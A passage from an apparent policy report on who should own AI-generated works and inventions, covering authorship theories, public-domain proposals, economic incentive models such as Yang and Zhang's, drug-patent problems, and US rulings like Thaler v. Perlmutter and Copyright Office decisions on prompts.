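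Elmahjub's main reply to users who claim authorship through persistent prompting is that steering the AI differs from executing the work. A prompt may be creative enough to have its own copyright, but that would cover only the prompt's wording, which people who copy the picture have not copied. Elmahjub denies that prompting can make someone the author of the output, but also advises claimants to keep a record of repeated prompts that shows "a clear creative trajectory", which is not wholly consistent. Such a record could distinguish a user who pursued a definite picture from one who waited for a lucky result. If it counts as evidence of authorship, then prompting can sometimes be part of authorship, and the line between raw output and human contribution is less sharp than Elmahjub's conclusion requires.

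### Authorship as communication

In *The Death of the AI Author*, Craig and Kerr (2021) base their argument on what an author is rather than on how a work is made. They see authorship as a form of communication through which people develop themselves and their relationships with one another. An AI system takes no part in this, however good its output becomes, so they argue that calling it an author is a category mistake. They also reject the romantic picture of the author as a solitary genius who creates from nothing, on which, in their view, people who credit machines with authorship rely.

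Craig and Kerr's argument has an advantage over Elmahjub's because it does not depend on how current models work. If a future system carried out every prompt exactly as the user imagined it, the causal chain would be intact, but the system would still not be an author in their sense.

It is less clear what their view implies for the user. A firm that publishes an AI-written advertisement is communicating with its customers and is certainly responsible for what the advertisement claims. Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, connects authorship with responsibility as well as with agency and expression. So an account that rules out the machine as author may leave some room for the person who adopts its words. That room is small, because someone who sends a friend a Shakespeare sonnet is also communicating but does not become its author. The user has no such claim to the lemma as long as they have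 neither read it nor shown it to anyone.

Blaszczyk, in *Impossibility of Emergent Works' Protection in U.S. and EU Copyright Law* (2023), draws a stronger conclusion from the absence of an author than the other works discussed here. Copyright protects works, and Blaszczyk argues that without an author there is no work in the legal sense. On this view, autonomous output is like a fact or an idea, which people can transform into something of their own but can't own as they find it. If Blaszczyk is right, courts don't need a presumption in favor of openness, because existing copyright law already doesn't cover autonomous output.

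### Protecting only what people add

Elmahjub would treat AI output the way copyright treats the *Odyssey*. Anyone may translate the poem, and a translator owns the translation but not Homer's story. If the user in the running example rewrote the advertisement's headline and rearranged its paragraphs, rivals could copy the picture and the remaining sentences, which the agent produced, but not the new headline or the arrangement.

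Because a click adds no expression, a company would gain nothing under this rule by having its agent pause for a human click, and a small edit would earn only a limited right.

The weakness is in the evidence, because rivals see only the finished advertisement. Claimants would have to produce drafts, editing logs and an account of their choices, which they can do if they plan ahead. Techdirt's *AI Is Making Many People Rethink Copyright* (2025) infers from the Copyright Office's position on prompts that "vast swathes" of the AI text, images and sound now online are in the public domain, but little of this material is labelled that way. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, describes the situation in Canada as deep uncertainty rather than formal assignment to the public domain. A cautious rival will avoid copying any part of the advertisement, which gives its owner more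 protection than the law does. A duty to label the machine-made parts would help, though people who profit from the uncertainty would have little reason to comply.

### Enclosure by volume

Elmahjub fears that copyright in raw output would create billions of works whose owners nobody could trace. Mazzi, in *Post-Human Creativity and the Evaluation of Intellectual Property Justifications* (2026), warns of perpetual monopolies on mass-produced content. She adds that copyright terms designed for slow human work may be far too long for something a machine makes in seconds. Grimmelmann tolerated ownership of chance results because each owner gets only a tiny share of what is possible, but that reasoning doesn't hold if one owner can claim all the shares.

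The "All the Music" project showed that this is feasible for short tunes. The lawyer Damien Riehl and the programmer Noah Rubin wrote software that generated every melody of twelve beats using eight notes. With eight choices on each beat, the number of melodies is

8 × 8 × … × 8 (twelve times) = 8¹² = 68,719,476,736,

or about 68.7 billion. Playing them at five seconds each would take nearly 11,000 years. Riehl and Rubin saved them all to disk and gave up any rights in them, hoping to protect songwriters from lawsuits over tunes that anyone might hit upon.

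If Riehl and Rubin had kept the rights to their melodies and sued songwriters, they would have had to prove that each one copied from them, because copyright does not prohibit independent creation. Hardly anyone has heard melody number 40 billion, so a songwriter who used it would have a good defense. The need to prove copying also limits how much the project can help songwriters. Its release cannot free a tune that somebody else had already written, so a songwriter who copied a hit is no better off because the same notes are on Riehl and Rubin's disk.

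The defense of independent creation does not fully protect songwriters, because they can copy a song without realizing it. In 1976 a US judge held that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". AI makes this problem worse. If an owner of machine-made melodies put billions of them online and a company trained its music model on them, a songwriter using that model could not be sure that a tune was independent, even if he or she had never heard any of the originals.

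Patents have no such limit, because they bind independent inventors too. A company that patented ten thousand molecules found by its AI agents could block a laboratory that found one of them independently. The cost of applying and the need to show a specific use for what it claims hold such a company back. Agents that can draft applications and plan experiments will probably lower both barriers.

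Mass publication can also keep inventions out of private hands. In US law, a published description that would let a chemist make a molecule can block a later patent on it, even if the description mentions no use for the molecule. An AI agent that published workable recipes for a million molecules might therefore prevent anyone from patenting the molecules themselves. That would be a gain for the public domain, but companies might then be less willing to pay for testing the few that could become drugs.

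### Who can make use of a commons

The main objection to these arguments comes from Chander and Sunder (2004), who are sympathetic to the public domain. *The Romance of the Public Domain* criticizes the belief that people will benefit equally from a resource because the law opens it to everyone. It begins with the ecologist Garrett Hardin's example of a pasture on which any herdsman may graze as many cattle as he likes. Hardin worried that the herdsmen would ruin the pasture, but Chander and Sunder observe that people without cattle get nothing from it.

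Their best evidence comes from genetics. The United States, the European Union and Japan had each set up a free database of DNA sequences, open to anyone with an internet connection. A Harvard Business School project found that Americans downloaded half the data. Apart from Japan, no country in Asia, Africa or Latin America downloaded more than one percent. About half the downloads from GenBank, the American database, went to commercial internet addresses.

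These figures are more than twenty years old, and they measure downloads, not benefits. A patient in Peru may benefit from a drug that a Boston company developed with free data. Cheap AI should also narrow the gap in skills, since a laboratory without a geneticist can rent an agent that can analyze DNA. It will narrow the gap in money less, because somebody still has to pay for clinical trials and factories. Model owners would benefit particularly from a commons of AI output, because they could train their next models on all of it for free and charge other people for the agents needed to exploit it.

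Chander and Sunder object that the usual choice between property and the public domain leaves out how the gains are distributed. Drug companies have insisted that plants and traditional remedies are free for all, then patented what they made from them. They could likewise take the agent's molecule without payment and patent an improved version. Chander and Sunder still see much to gain from the free flow of genetic data, and they do not conclude that everything needs an owner. Ownership could easily make the distribution more unequal, since small laboratories that now use a sequence for free would have to pay for it.

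### Share-alike terms

Programmers devised a way to stop people from claiming exclusive control over improvements to shared work. The operating system Linux comes with a license that lets anyone use, copy and change it, but whoever distributes a changed version has to pass on the same freedoms. When IBM spent a billion dollars improving Linux, others could use the distributed improvements on the same terms. Chander and Sunder credit the license with bringing down prices. In early 2004, Walmart sold a Linux computer for $199, while its cheapest Windows machine cost $308.

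The Creative Commons licenses offer similar terms, known as "share-alike", for art and writing. In March 2004, about half of the works under these licenses carried the share-alike condition, and roughly three-quarters barred commercial use. Only 2 percent came with no conditions, so hardly anyone chose a pure public domain, even among people who had decided to give their work away.

Elmahjub's proposal has a problem because share-alike terms depend on copyright. The Linux programmers can enforce their license because they own the code and can sue for infringement. Nobody would own raw AI output, so nobody could license it on terms that bind strangers. A contract would bind only the customer who agreed to it, not someone else who found the file. Lawmakers could require anyone who builds on unauthored output to share the improvements, but that would be a new restriction on using the public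 domain, and by Elmahjub's own standard its supporters would have to justify it.

### A fee for commercial use

Another answer is a paying public domain, or *domaine public payant*, in which anyone may use a work whose copyright has expired without asking permission but must pay a fee. Victor Hugo argued for a version of this in 1878, with the money going to authors' heirs, and Argentina introduced one in 1958 to finance a national arts fund. A government could charge a similar fee for commercial use of AI output. If the fee were 2 percent of sales, a company that sold $10 million worth of a public-domain molecule would pay $200,000, and a student who made some for an experiment would pay nothing.

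Chander and Sunder discuss a scheme similar to this one, called a liability rule, in which outsiders may use a community's plants or traditional knowledge without its consent but must pay a price set by a tribunal. If several communities have the same plant, the fixed fee prevents a company from making them compete until the price is close to zero. The same reasoning applies to AI output. When thousands of users can rent an agent that finds the same molecule, none of them can charge much for it, but a government could still collect the fee.

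To collect the fee, the government would have to know which products contain AI output, and companies would have a reason to hide it or to make enough changes to claim the result as their own. The government would also have to decide who gets the money. Chander and Sunder raise this problem for payments to farming communities, where farmers who know how to file a claim may collect more than landless neighbors who share the same knowledge. They define the public domain as resources that people may use for free or for a nominal sum, so AI output that carried a substantial fee would no longer qualify. Such a fee would amount to public ownership of part of the income, much like a public wealth fund.

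### What can enter the public domain at all

A public-domain rule could cover some of what came out of the running example, but not everything.

| Item | Can it enter the public domain? | What other people could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | Yes, apart from the user's own edits | Reuse the words and pictures |
| Program | Yes, but only in practice if the code gets out | Run it, change it and sell it |
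| Candidate molecule | Yes, if someone publishes it and nobody holds a patent | Make it, test it and sell it |
| Lemma | Yes, on publication | Use it in any proof or program |
| Ranking service | No | Offer a competing service |
| 50,000 dollars in fees | No | Nothing |

Rivals may copy the idea of a service that ranks molecules, but no rule about authorship obliges the user to do that work for them for free. The user can also keep the code secret, because the public domain lets people copy material they already have but doesn't entitle them to demand material they don't. Making published work free to copy therefore also gives people a reason to publish less.

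All of the 50,000 dollars came from the service, so putting the advertisement, the lemma and the molecule into the public domain would not reduce it. Future fees would fall only if competitors obtained the program or wrote one as good. The rule also wouldn't affect the 45,000 dollars that the model owner might charge for the run, because access to a model is a service too.

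## Economic models of ownership as an incentive

Under the incentive argument, a right to exclude others from the agent's advertisement, program or molecule is justified only if nobody would have made it, or made it useful, without that right. That depends mostly on what these things cost and how quickly a rival can copy them.

### What exclusion buys and what it costs

Suppose 100,000 people have some use for the program that ranks compounds, and the most each would pay for a year's use ranges evenly from nothing to $100. Writing the program costs $1 million, and extra copies cost nothing. If rivals can copy it freely, they will drive the price toward zero, and anyone who foresees this will not spend the $1 million.

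An owner who can exclude copiers earns the most by charging $50. At that price, 50,000 people buy the program, the owner takes in $2.5 million a year, and the program is worth $1.25 million more to the buyers than they pay. The other 50,000 people go without it, although it would have been worth $1.25 million to them and serving them would have cost nothing. That loss is worth accepting if the program would not otherwise exist.

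Now suppose an AI agent can write the same program for $5,000. The owner's revenue is almost $7,000 a day, so a one-day head start over copiers would cover the cost. If the right lasts longer than that, users are $3.75 million a year worse off than they would be with free copies. Two-thirds of that goes to the owner as economic rent, which is income beyond what was needed to get the program made, and the rest benefits no one.

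The developer may not have even a day before rivals with their own AI agents copy the program. But once writing it costs less than $100, the user who values it most has a reason to write it for private use, even if everyone else copies it immediately.

A valuable ownership right can also draw too many people into the same search. If a patent on a molecule is worth $2.5 million, 500 users might each spend $5,000 on agents racing to find it, using up the patent's whole value when one user's search would have been enough. Gabison expects a similar excess if users get the rights, because AI makes inventing so cheap that they would keep going even when further inventions cost society more than they are worth.

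### Four kinds of work

This calculation assumes that production is the expensive part. A useful AI product takes four kinds of work: training the model, directing it, selecting the good output, and testing the result and bringing it to market.

Training has the largest fixed cost of the four for most products, but a rival who copies the advertisement does not get the model that produced it. The model owner can still charge for access, as it did when it charged 45,000 dollars for the run. The user directed the model with one sentence. Directing a model can take far longer, and good direction may become the scarce part if Lemley is right that creativity will increasingly lie in asking the right questions. Someone who copies the output benefits from a good question without having to think of it.

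When most of an AI's output is bad, finding the good results takes a lot of work. An agent may propose ten thousand molecules in an afternoon. Knowing which three are worth making is valuable, and publication gives that knowledge to everybody. Testing and commercialization take the longest and, for drugs, are extremely expensive. Once a trial has shown that a medicine works, rivals who see the result do not have to repeat the trial.

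The owner of an output earns the same amount from it whether they did all of the work or only the part that took the least effort.

### The user, the model owner or nobody

The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson made the classic case for giving ownership to the user in 1986, when computers produced little worth copying, and restated it in a later column for Communications of the ACM. The user has the output, has noticed that it might be worth money, and is usually best placed to judge and exploit its value. Raw output often needs editing before it will sell, and if anyone needs an incentive to do that work, it is the user. The user has already paid the software's owner for the right to generate output with it. Samuelson also doubts that courts or the Copyright Office could generally tell AI output from human work.

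Most of these are reasons to reward selecting and commercializing the output. They fit the user of 1986 better than the user in the running example, whose agent found the commercial opportunity, wrote the copy and ran the business. Samuelson also argues only that the user should own the output if anyone has to, and leaves open whether anyone does.

Gabison thinks nobody should own what AI produces. The analysis considers how giving ownership to the AI's creator, the firm that buys the machine, the person who operates it or the AI itself would change what the others do. A creator who owned everything its machines invented would have more reason to build them, but buyers would pay less for them. If the buyer owned the inventions, operators would have less reason to use the machine well. A study of universities that Gabison cites gives this some support. It found that laws giving inventions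 to the university rather than the researcher were associated with fewer patent sales, though not with significantly less licensing or significantly fewer spin-off companies. Ownership by the AI would discourage everyone, since nobody would run a machine whose results they could not use.

If bargaining were free, the law's choice of first owner would matter much less. Under the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, the parties would trade the right until it reached whoever could do most with it, and the law's choice would affect only who paid whom. But a creator who sells a machine may never meet the person who operates it. Gabison therefore thinks bargaining costs would be lowest if the buyer held the right, because the buyer has to deal with both the creator and the operator anyway.

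The company that trains a model now usually keeps it and rents out access, so the model's creator is also its owner and has a contract with every user from the day the user opens an account. This arrangement removes most of the time and expense of bargaining over who owns the output, though small customers must accept the company's terms or go without the service.

Because every assignment of ownership discourages somebody, Gabison would leave the output in the public domain. Courts would then not have to decide whether a person contributed 51 percent of an invention. Model owners could still charge by use, take a royalty by contract or keep their AI for themselves. Gabison acknowledges that firms without patents usually rely on secrecy and on being first, and that AI weakens both by making products easier to take apart and helping rivals catch up sooner. But Gabison answers that AI can also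 make products harder to duplicate and help sellers charge each customer as much as that customer will pay. Both effects are plausible, and theory alone cannot show which is larger.

Gabison also argues, less convincingly, that a right to unforeseen inventions rewards luck and cannot encourage anyone to build an AI, because nobody invests for income they do not expect. But a company can expect its agents to find some valuable molecules without foreseeing any particular one, just as an oil company drills without knowing which wells will produce oil.

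### Yang and Zhang's model

The arguments so far show the direction of each incentive but not its strength. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang 2024, revised December 2025) models these incentives formally for creative work rather than inventions. It analyzes together two policies that lawyers usually discuss separately, namely what AI companies owe for training data and how far copyright protects AI output.

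1. A regulator sets two numbers. One is *f*, the compensation the AI company must pay for each work it trains on. At *f* = 0, training is free. The other is φ, or AI-copyrightability, the protection AI output gets relative to human work. At φ = 1 the two have equal protection.
2. In the first period, the AI company offers a model of quality *X*, between 0 and 1, at a price *p*. Each creator makes a work alone, makes one with AI, or makes nothing.
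3. In the second period, the company acquires training data, improves the model and sets a new price. The creators then choose again.

The lowest possible φ is above zero because people can still sell unprotected work. According to a study that Yang and Zhang cite, prices for AI-made art on freelancing platforms fell by only about 32 percent after a US court denied such art copyright.

In one economic model, a good work is worth 1 to consumers and any other work is worth nothing. Creators differ only in skill, *x*, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone working alone makes a good work with probability *x*, while someone using AI does so with probability λ*X* + (1 − λ)*x*. The degree of automation, λ, runs from 0, where the result depends entirely on the person, to 1, where it depends entirely on the AI, which succeeds with probability *X*.

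The creator of a good human work collects a share β of its value, and consumers keep the rest. For a good AI work, the creator's share shrinks to φβ. If working alone costs *c*H, and working with AI costs the creator *c*A in effort plus the price *p*, the expected payoffs are:

- working alone: β*x* − *c*H
- working with AI: φβ[λ*X* + (1 − λ)*x*] − *c*A − *p*
- making nothing: 0

As creators' skill rises, their payoff from working alone grows faster than their payoff from using AI. Two skill thresholds therefore divide them into three groups. The least skilled create nothing, those in the middle use AI, and the most skilled work alone. When the AI gets better or cheaper, the middle group expands to include some people who would have created nothing and some who would have worked alone.

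### A worked example

Yang and Zhang's illustrations set the human cost at 0.3, the AI cost at 0.05, and both β and λ at 0.6. Several start from a model quality of 0.4. The AI is free in the first period. With these values, a creator of skill *x* expects 0.6*x* − 0.3 from working alone and φ(0.144 + 0.24*x*) − 0.05 from using AI. At φ = 0.6, the payoff from using AI is 0.036 + 0.144*x*, which equals the payoff from working alone when *x* is about 0.74. The 26 percent of creators with skill above that level work alone.

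The table extends the calculation to other levels of protection. The figures are this report's own, derived from Yang and Zhang's formulas, and the shares are rounded.

| | φ = 1 | φ = 0.6 | φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators working alone | 0% | 26% | 44% |
| Creators using AI | 100% | 74% | 46% |
| Creators making nothing | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Good works per 100 creators | 44 | 51 | 52 |
| Value consumers keep, per 100 creators | 18 | 27 | 28 |
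| Creators' income after costs, per 100 creators | 21 | 12 | 8 |
| Quality of the next model, if it trains only on this period's good human work and pays nothing | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Full protection yields the fewest good works because it makes AI profitable even for creators who are better than the model. The most skilled creator always succeeds without AI and only 64 percent of the time with it, but still earns slightly more using AI because it is so cheap. At φ = 0.3, some creators drop out, but they were the least likely to make anything good. Consumers and creators together are best off at φ = 0.6, but only slightly better off than under full protection.

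Human input hardly matters when λ = 1, because a user's skill doesn't affect the AI's output. If the model's quality is also much higher, at 0.9, everyone's payoff from using AI is 0.54φ − 0.05. By the same calculation, the share of creators working alone is 0 percent at φ = 1 and about 31 percent at φ = 0.3.

In this version, almost any protection is enough to get AI works made, because using AI is profitable at any φ above about 0.09. Above about 0.65, nobody works alone, and further protection only changes who gets the money in that period. Raising φ from 0.65 to 1 produces no additional good works and cuts what consumers keep from 55 to 36 per 100 creators.

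Very weak protection is also wasteful here. At φ = 0.3, nearly a third of creators still work by hand, even though a cheap model this good could do the same work. Consumers and creators together get 75 per 100 creators at that level, compared with 85 at φ = 0.65.

### Plentiful and scarce training data

The outcome in the second period depends on where the training data come from. Yang and Zhang first suppose that the AI company has plenty of unused old material, which they think is true of video generation. In that case, new human work hardly matters to the company, and charging it for data only makes its model worse. Free training gives the best model, the highest income for creators in that period and the highest total welfare.

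Stronger protection for AI output always raises creators' income when data are plentiful. If the first model is good enough, full protection with free training also maximizes total welfare. Where the company has to pay for data, protection helps finance the better model, since creators will pay more for a tool whose output they can sell for more. Consumers would choose much weaker protection than the level that maximizes total welfare, because protection lets creators charge them more for each good work.

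Text models are closer to the opposite case, in which the company has used up the old material and depends on what people write now. Strong protection then does harm later, because it draws skilled people to AI and, in Yang and Zhang's model, only good human work can improve the next system. In their example formula, halving an AI model's distance from perfection always takes the same amount of new data. With their figure for training efficiency, the next AI model in the table reaches a quality of 0.89 if φ is 0.3 but stays at 0.4 if φ is 1, because in that case nobody has made anything for it to learn from.

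Paying creators for training data counteracts this. If *f* is 0.2 and the company buys every good human work, working alone pays 0.8*x* − 0.3. With this payment, the share of creators who work alone under full protection rises from zero to about 30 percent. But if *f* is too high, the company stops buying and creators receive no payment for their data, so a moderate payment works best.

When data are scarce, the regulator therefore has to set the two policies together, pairing free training with weak protection for AI output and paid training with strong protection. If US courts hold that training is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, training is free (*f* = 0). Yang and Zhang conclude that a regulator who wanted the best possible models should then protect AI output as little as possible. In all their scarce-data examples, a regulator who cared only about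 consumers would choose the weakest protection (the lowest φ), whatever the courts decided about training.

Several assumptions limit how far these results apply to agents. One is that buyers can tell AI work from human work. Creators have a reason to pass off AI work as their own whenever φ is below 1, and Yang and Zhang rely on labelling laws, detection tools and penalties for fraud to prevent it. If Samuelson's doubts on this point are right, they undermine any rule that gives AI output less protection. Another assumption is that consumers buy from creators rather than prompting the AI themselves. A reader who can generate a good story will not pay much for somebody else's, so ownership may be worth less than the model implies. Yang and Zhang also leave out what companies learn from users' feedback, which could ease a shortage of data.

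The model's main limitation in explaining the division of income is that competition leaves the AI company with no profit, so the company charges just enough to cover the cost of its data. The model can show how protection divides value between creators and consumers, but not who gets rich, because a monopoly could take much of the creators' income by raising *p*.

### Who pays for training data

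In that model, the regulator sets the price of training data. *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans 2024) considers when content producers and AI companies could agree on a price. A "small" model, such as a chatbot that answers questions about one television series, depends on material that everyone can identify, so the producer and the AI company can negotiate over it. The producer risks leakage, meaning that some customers get the original content through the AI without paying for it. In Gans's main case, a 20 percent chance of leakage cuts the producer's revenue by 20 percent.

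Copyright gives higher total welfare for these small models. The producer has to invest in the series before the negotiation starts, and without copyright it would then bargain from a weak position. Expecting this, it would make a worse series.

A "large" model learns from so much material that no such negotiation is possible, and nobody knows in advance which works it will harm. Whether it is better to ban or permit unlicensed training therefore depends on how much the material helps the model compared with how much the model is likely to harm the people who supplied it.

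Gans proposes letting AI companies train on everything and letting content owners sue afterward for lost profits above a threshold. For example, with a threshold of $10,000, a newspaper that lost $5 million could sue, but a blogger who lost $50 could not. Gans shows that this can do better than either a ban or free use, because the AI company gets its data and the content owners with the most to lose keep their incentive to invest.

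The scheme pays authors for the harm they suffer, not for what their work contributes to the model. An author whose textbook was very useful in training the model would get nothing if the book kept selling. This is sensible if the aim is to keep people writing, but it will disappoint anyone who thinks the author deserves a share of what the model earns.

### Cheap inventions and expensive tests

There is a good incentive case for protecting some inventions even if inventing becomes nearly free, because testing them is still expensive. An idea for a drug is of little use until clinical trials show that the drug is safe and works. *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* (Roin 2009) explains that a company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials, while makers of generic copies can rely on the results without repeating them. Patents keep those copies off the market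 for ten to fourteen years on average.

But an examiner grants a patent only if the idea was new and would not have been obvious to a skilled person, however much a drug's trials would cost. Roin finds the obviousness test especially perverse because it counts against a drug if researchers could reasonably have expected it to work. The candidates that look most promising at the start are therefore often the hardest to patent, and more of them become obvious as science advances.

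AI could make this problem much worse. Gabison suggests that examiners may have to imagine a skilled person who also has an AI, and almost anything an agent finds could look obvious to that person. Together with mass publication by agents, this could leave a great many promising drugs that no company wants to test.

Companies already behave as Roin describes. Before trials begin, they check at least three times whether a drug is patentable, and they often drop those with weak protection. The Incidental Economist's *How the patent system fails to encourage potentially valuable drugs* mentions an anti-inflammatory drug that lost its patent because an academic article had already disclosed it. Roin's slides for a 2012 conference (National Health Council, 2019) list refused patent applications concerning stroke, tuberculosis and malaria. According to the slides, outsiders can see such refusals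 only when the applicant appeals.

This is good evidence that drug companies care about patents, but weaker evidence of how many useful medicines the public has lost. Roin concedes that nobody can know how many of the abandoned drugs would have worked, since companies dropped them so early. Some companies will also have developed a patentable drug for the same disease instead.

OpenAI's recent work on proteins illustrates the gap between proposing a molecule and knowing that it does anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), reports that 35 of the 322 small proteins in the first round bound, or about 11 percent. GPT-6.2 designed their shapes, and specialized models supplied the sequences and screened the candidates.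 The original paper on one specialized model, RFdiffusion, had reported a 19 percent binding rate. Redesigning parts of existing antibodies worked much better, with 70 and 66 percent of the new versions binding their targets in two sets of tests.

The laboratory made and tested about nine of the new proteins for every one that bound. Even a protein that binds to its target may be toxic or do nothing for the patient. Better models will probably raise the hit rate and make selection cheaper. They will reduce the cost of trials less, because doctors still have to give the drug to people and wait for the results.

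### Shorter and narrower rights

If the expensive work is testing, a full twenty-year patent for whoever ran the agent is an indirect way to pay for it. Governments have several alternatives, and the simplest is a shorter term. The United Kingdom and New Zealand passed laws decades ago that gave computer-generated works a short term of copyright, as Samuelson notes in Communications of the ACM. The British term is 50 years, which is short for copyright but still longer than a patent lasts.

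A one-month term would be generous for a program that costs $5,000 to write and earns almost $7,000 a day. But terms of the same length affect different products very differently. An advertisement earns most of its money within weeks, so a one-year term would be almost as good as full protection. A molecule earns nothing during trials, so a one-year right that started at its discovery would be worthless.

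Gabison also suggests higher filing and renewal fees. A $1,000 fee would hardly deter someone with one good molecule, but a company claiming ten thousand speculative ones would pay $10 million. Research that Gabison cites found that patents became more valuable after the United States introduced renewal fees in 1982, presumably because owners stopped bothering with the weak ones. However, large companies can afford such fees more easily than individual users, so the fees could increase concentration.

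In *Artificial Creativity*, Dornis (2020) wants legislatures to protect what AI makes autonomously, and fears that parts of the industry may otherwise decline or develop in ways that cannot be reversed. Until they do, Dornis would have courts apply the doctrine of misappropriation, which lets a business stop a competitor from exploiting its investment. In a 1918 case between two news agencies, the US Supreme Court refused to recognize copyright in the news itself but recognized a "quasi-property" in it, because the Associated Press could not otherwise recover the cost of gathering it.

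A claim like this is much narrower than ownership. The user could stop a rival agency from selling the advertisement as its own, but could not stop a student from copying the picture. The claim also depends on a substantial investment. The Associated Press paid for correspondents and telegraph lines, whereas an AI agent may make an advertisement for a few cents.

Prizes avoid exclusion because the sponsor pays once and anyone can then use the result. In 1714 the British Parliament offered one for a device that would help sailors find their longitude. The sponsor has to know what it wants and roughly what that is worth, so a prize would suit a new antibiotic better than a molecule that an AI agent found by accident. A prize could also pay for a lemma, which nobody can own.

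Roin proposes rewarding companies that complete the trials successfully. The US Food and Drug Administration would refuse to approve generic copies of their drugs for a long fixed period, whether or not the drugs had patents. Roin prefers this to looser patent standards, which companies could abuse, and to publicly funded trials, which would be hard to run well. US law already imposed some delays on generics in 2009, but Roin thought they were rarely long enough. In 2010 Congress gave new biological drugs, which include most protein drugs, twelve years of this kind of protection. A protein designed by AI could therefore be worth testing even if nobody could patent it.

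A rival that runs its own trials may still sell the same drug, so this right takes less from the public than a patent does, but it gives nothing to the person who found the molecule. A user without a patent would have trouble selling the discovery because, as the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in 1962, a buyer cannot judge information without seeing it and has no need to pay after seeing it. A confidentiality agreement can help, but not much if the buyer can rent the same AI agent. Most of the income would therefore go to companies that can afford the trials.

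## Court rulings and statutes on output with little human input

Judges and officials have had to decide who owns particular AI outputs, and their reasons are evidence of which arguments institutions accept. But judges mostly apply statutes written before generative AI existed, so a good argument can lose because the statute gives no basis for it.

### A picture with no human author

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the machine had created the picture autonomously. The Office refused. A district court upheld the refusal in August 2023, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026, according to the Congressional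 Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026). Declining review doesn't mean the justices endorsed the ruling, but no US court has recognized copyright in a work without a human author.

The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the appeals judges in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. Millett (2025) explained for the court that a copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and that the author's widow or children can inherit certain rights. An owner must sign a document to transfer a copyright, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. A machine has no lifespan in this sense, no family and no signature, and in Millett's view it has no intentions. The Copyright Office had adopted a human-author rule in 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act, and the judges inferred that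 Congress meant to keep it.

This part of the ruling rests on the judges' reading of what legislators meant in 1976, not on desert, incentives or the public domain. Congress could therefore change the rule with an ordinary statute, unless the Constitution also requires a human author, as the Copyright Office thinks it does. The judges left that question open.

Millett's list of human attributes includes the legal capacity to own property, since a copyright belongs to its author from the moment of creation. But she added that no single item was essential. Married women in nineteenth-century America, for example, counted as authors even when the law barred them from owning their copyrights. A law that let AI systems hold property would therefore not make them authors.

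Thaler objected that the human-authorship rule would discourage creativity. The D.C. Circuit (2025) answered that machines "do not respond to economic incentives", and that people like Thaler can still get rights in works they make with an AI's help. It also repeated the Supreme Court's old view that the owner's reward is "a secondary consideration" next to the public's benefit. This reasoning rests almost entirely on incentives and leaves little room for the idea that creators deserve ownership. The closest thing to Locke's labor argument is the district court's requirement of an originator with "the capacity for intellectual, creative, or artistic labor", quoted in AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again* (2025). That requirement concerns only the creator's ability to labor, not the amount of work done.

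The court's answer on incentives is incomplete, because Thaler, who built the machine, can respond to money. Under the ruling he still has an incentive to make pictures with an AI's help, but copyright gives none to someone who builds or runs an agent that works alone, which is the case that matters as human input approaches zero. This may do no harm where output costs very little to produce. The judges had no evidence either way, and said Congress would have to deal with it if the rule ever held back creative work. They also accepted that people might one day build machines that respond to incentives, and cited the android Data from *Star Trek* as an example.

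Thaler also argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee, since US law considers an employer to be the author of what an employee makes at work. The judges replied that the work-for-hire rule passes on a copyright that a human being has already earned by creating something, so there was nothing to pass on. Locke thought a master owned both the turf his servant cut and the grass his horse ate, but American copyright law counts only work done by a human, like the servant's.

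Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had made and used the machine. The courts never ruled on this argument because he had told the Copyright Office that no human contributed to the picture, and he could not later claim otherwise. The case therefore settles less than its fame suggests, since nearly every other claimant will make the same argument.

### Prompts and control

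The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the fullest official account of how much a person must contribute to hold copyright. The report, which followed a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments, concludes that people who use AI as an aid keep the copyright in their own work, but that prompts alone do not give them enough control over the output to own it, at least with the technology generally available in January 2025. Users can own whatever they wrote or drew themselves, if it is still perceptible in the output, and their creative arrangement or modification of what the AI produced.

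Like Elmahjub, the Copyright Office holds that a prompt supplies only an idea. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Office sees a prompter as a client who hires an artist and gives general directions. But the prompter is worse off than that client, because an AI system, unlike an artist, has no copyright to sell. Even if the model owner's terms of service assign all rights in the output to the user, the user gets nothing if the law never created any.

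By January 2025 the US Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works that include AI-generated material, and a year later its lawyers put the number in the thousands. These counts are a poor measure of how much AI output anyone owns, because each registration covers only the human author's part. For the graphic novel *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office accepted the text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves, which came from the image generator Midjourney. For *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, registered in January 2025, the user had replaced regions of an image about 35 times. The copyright covers the choice and arrangement of those pieces, so a rival could copy any one of them without infringing.

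Jason Allen's suit over *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* will test the rule on prompts. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four candidates each time. He picked one, asked for variations on it, picked again, then touched up the result in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office offered to register his own changes if he disclaimed the rest. He declined, so the case is about the image Midjourney generated.

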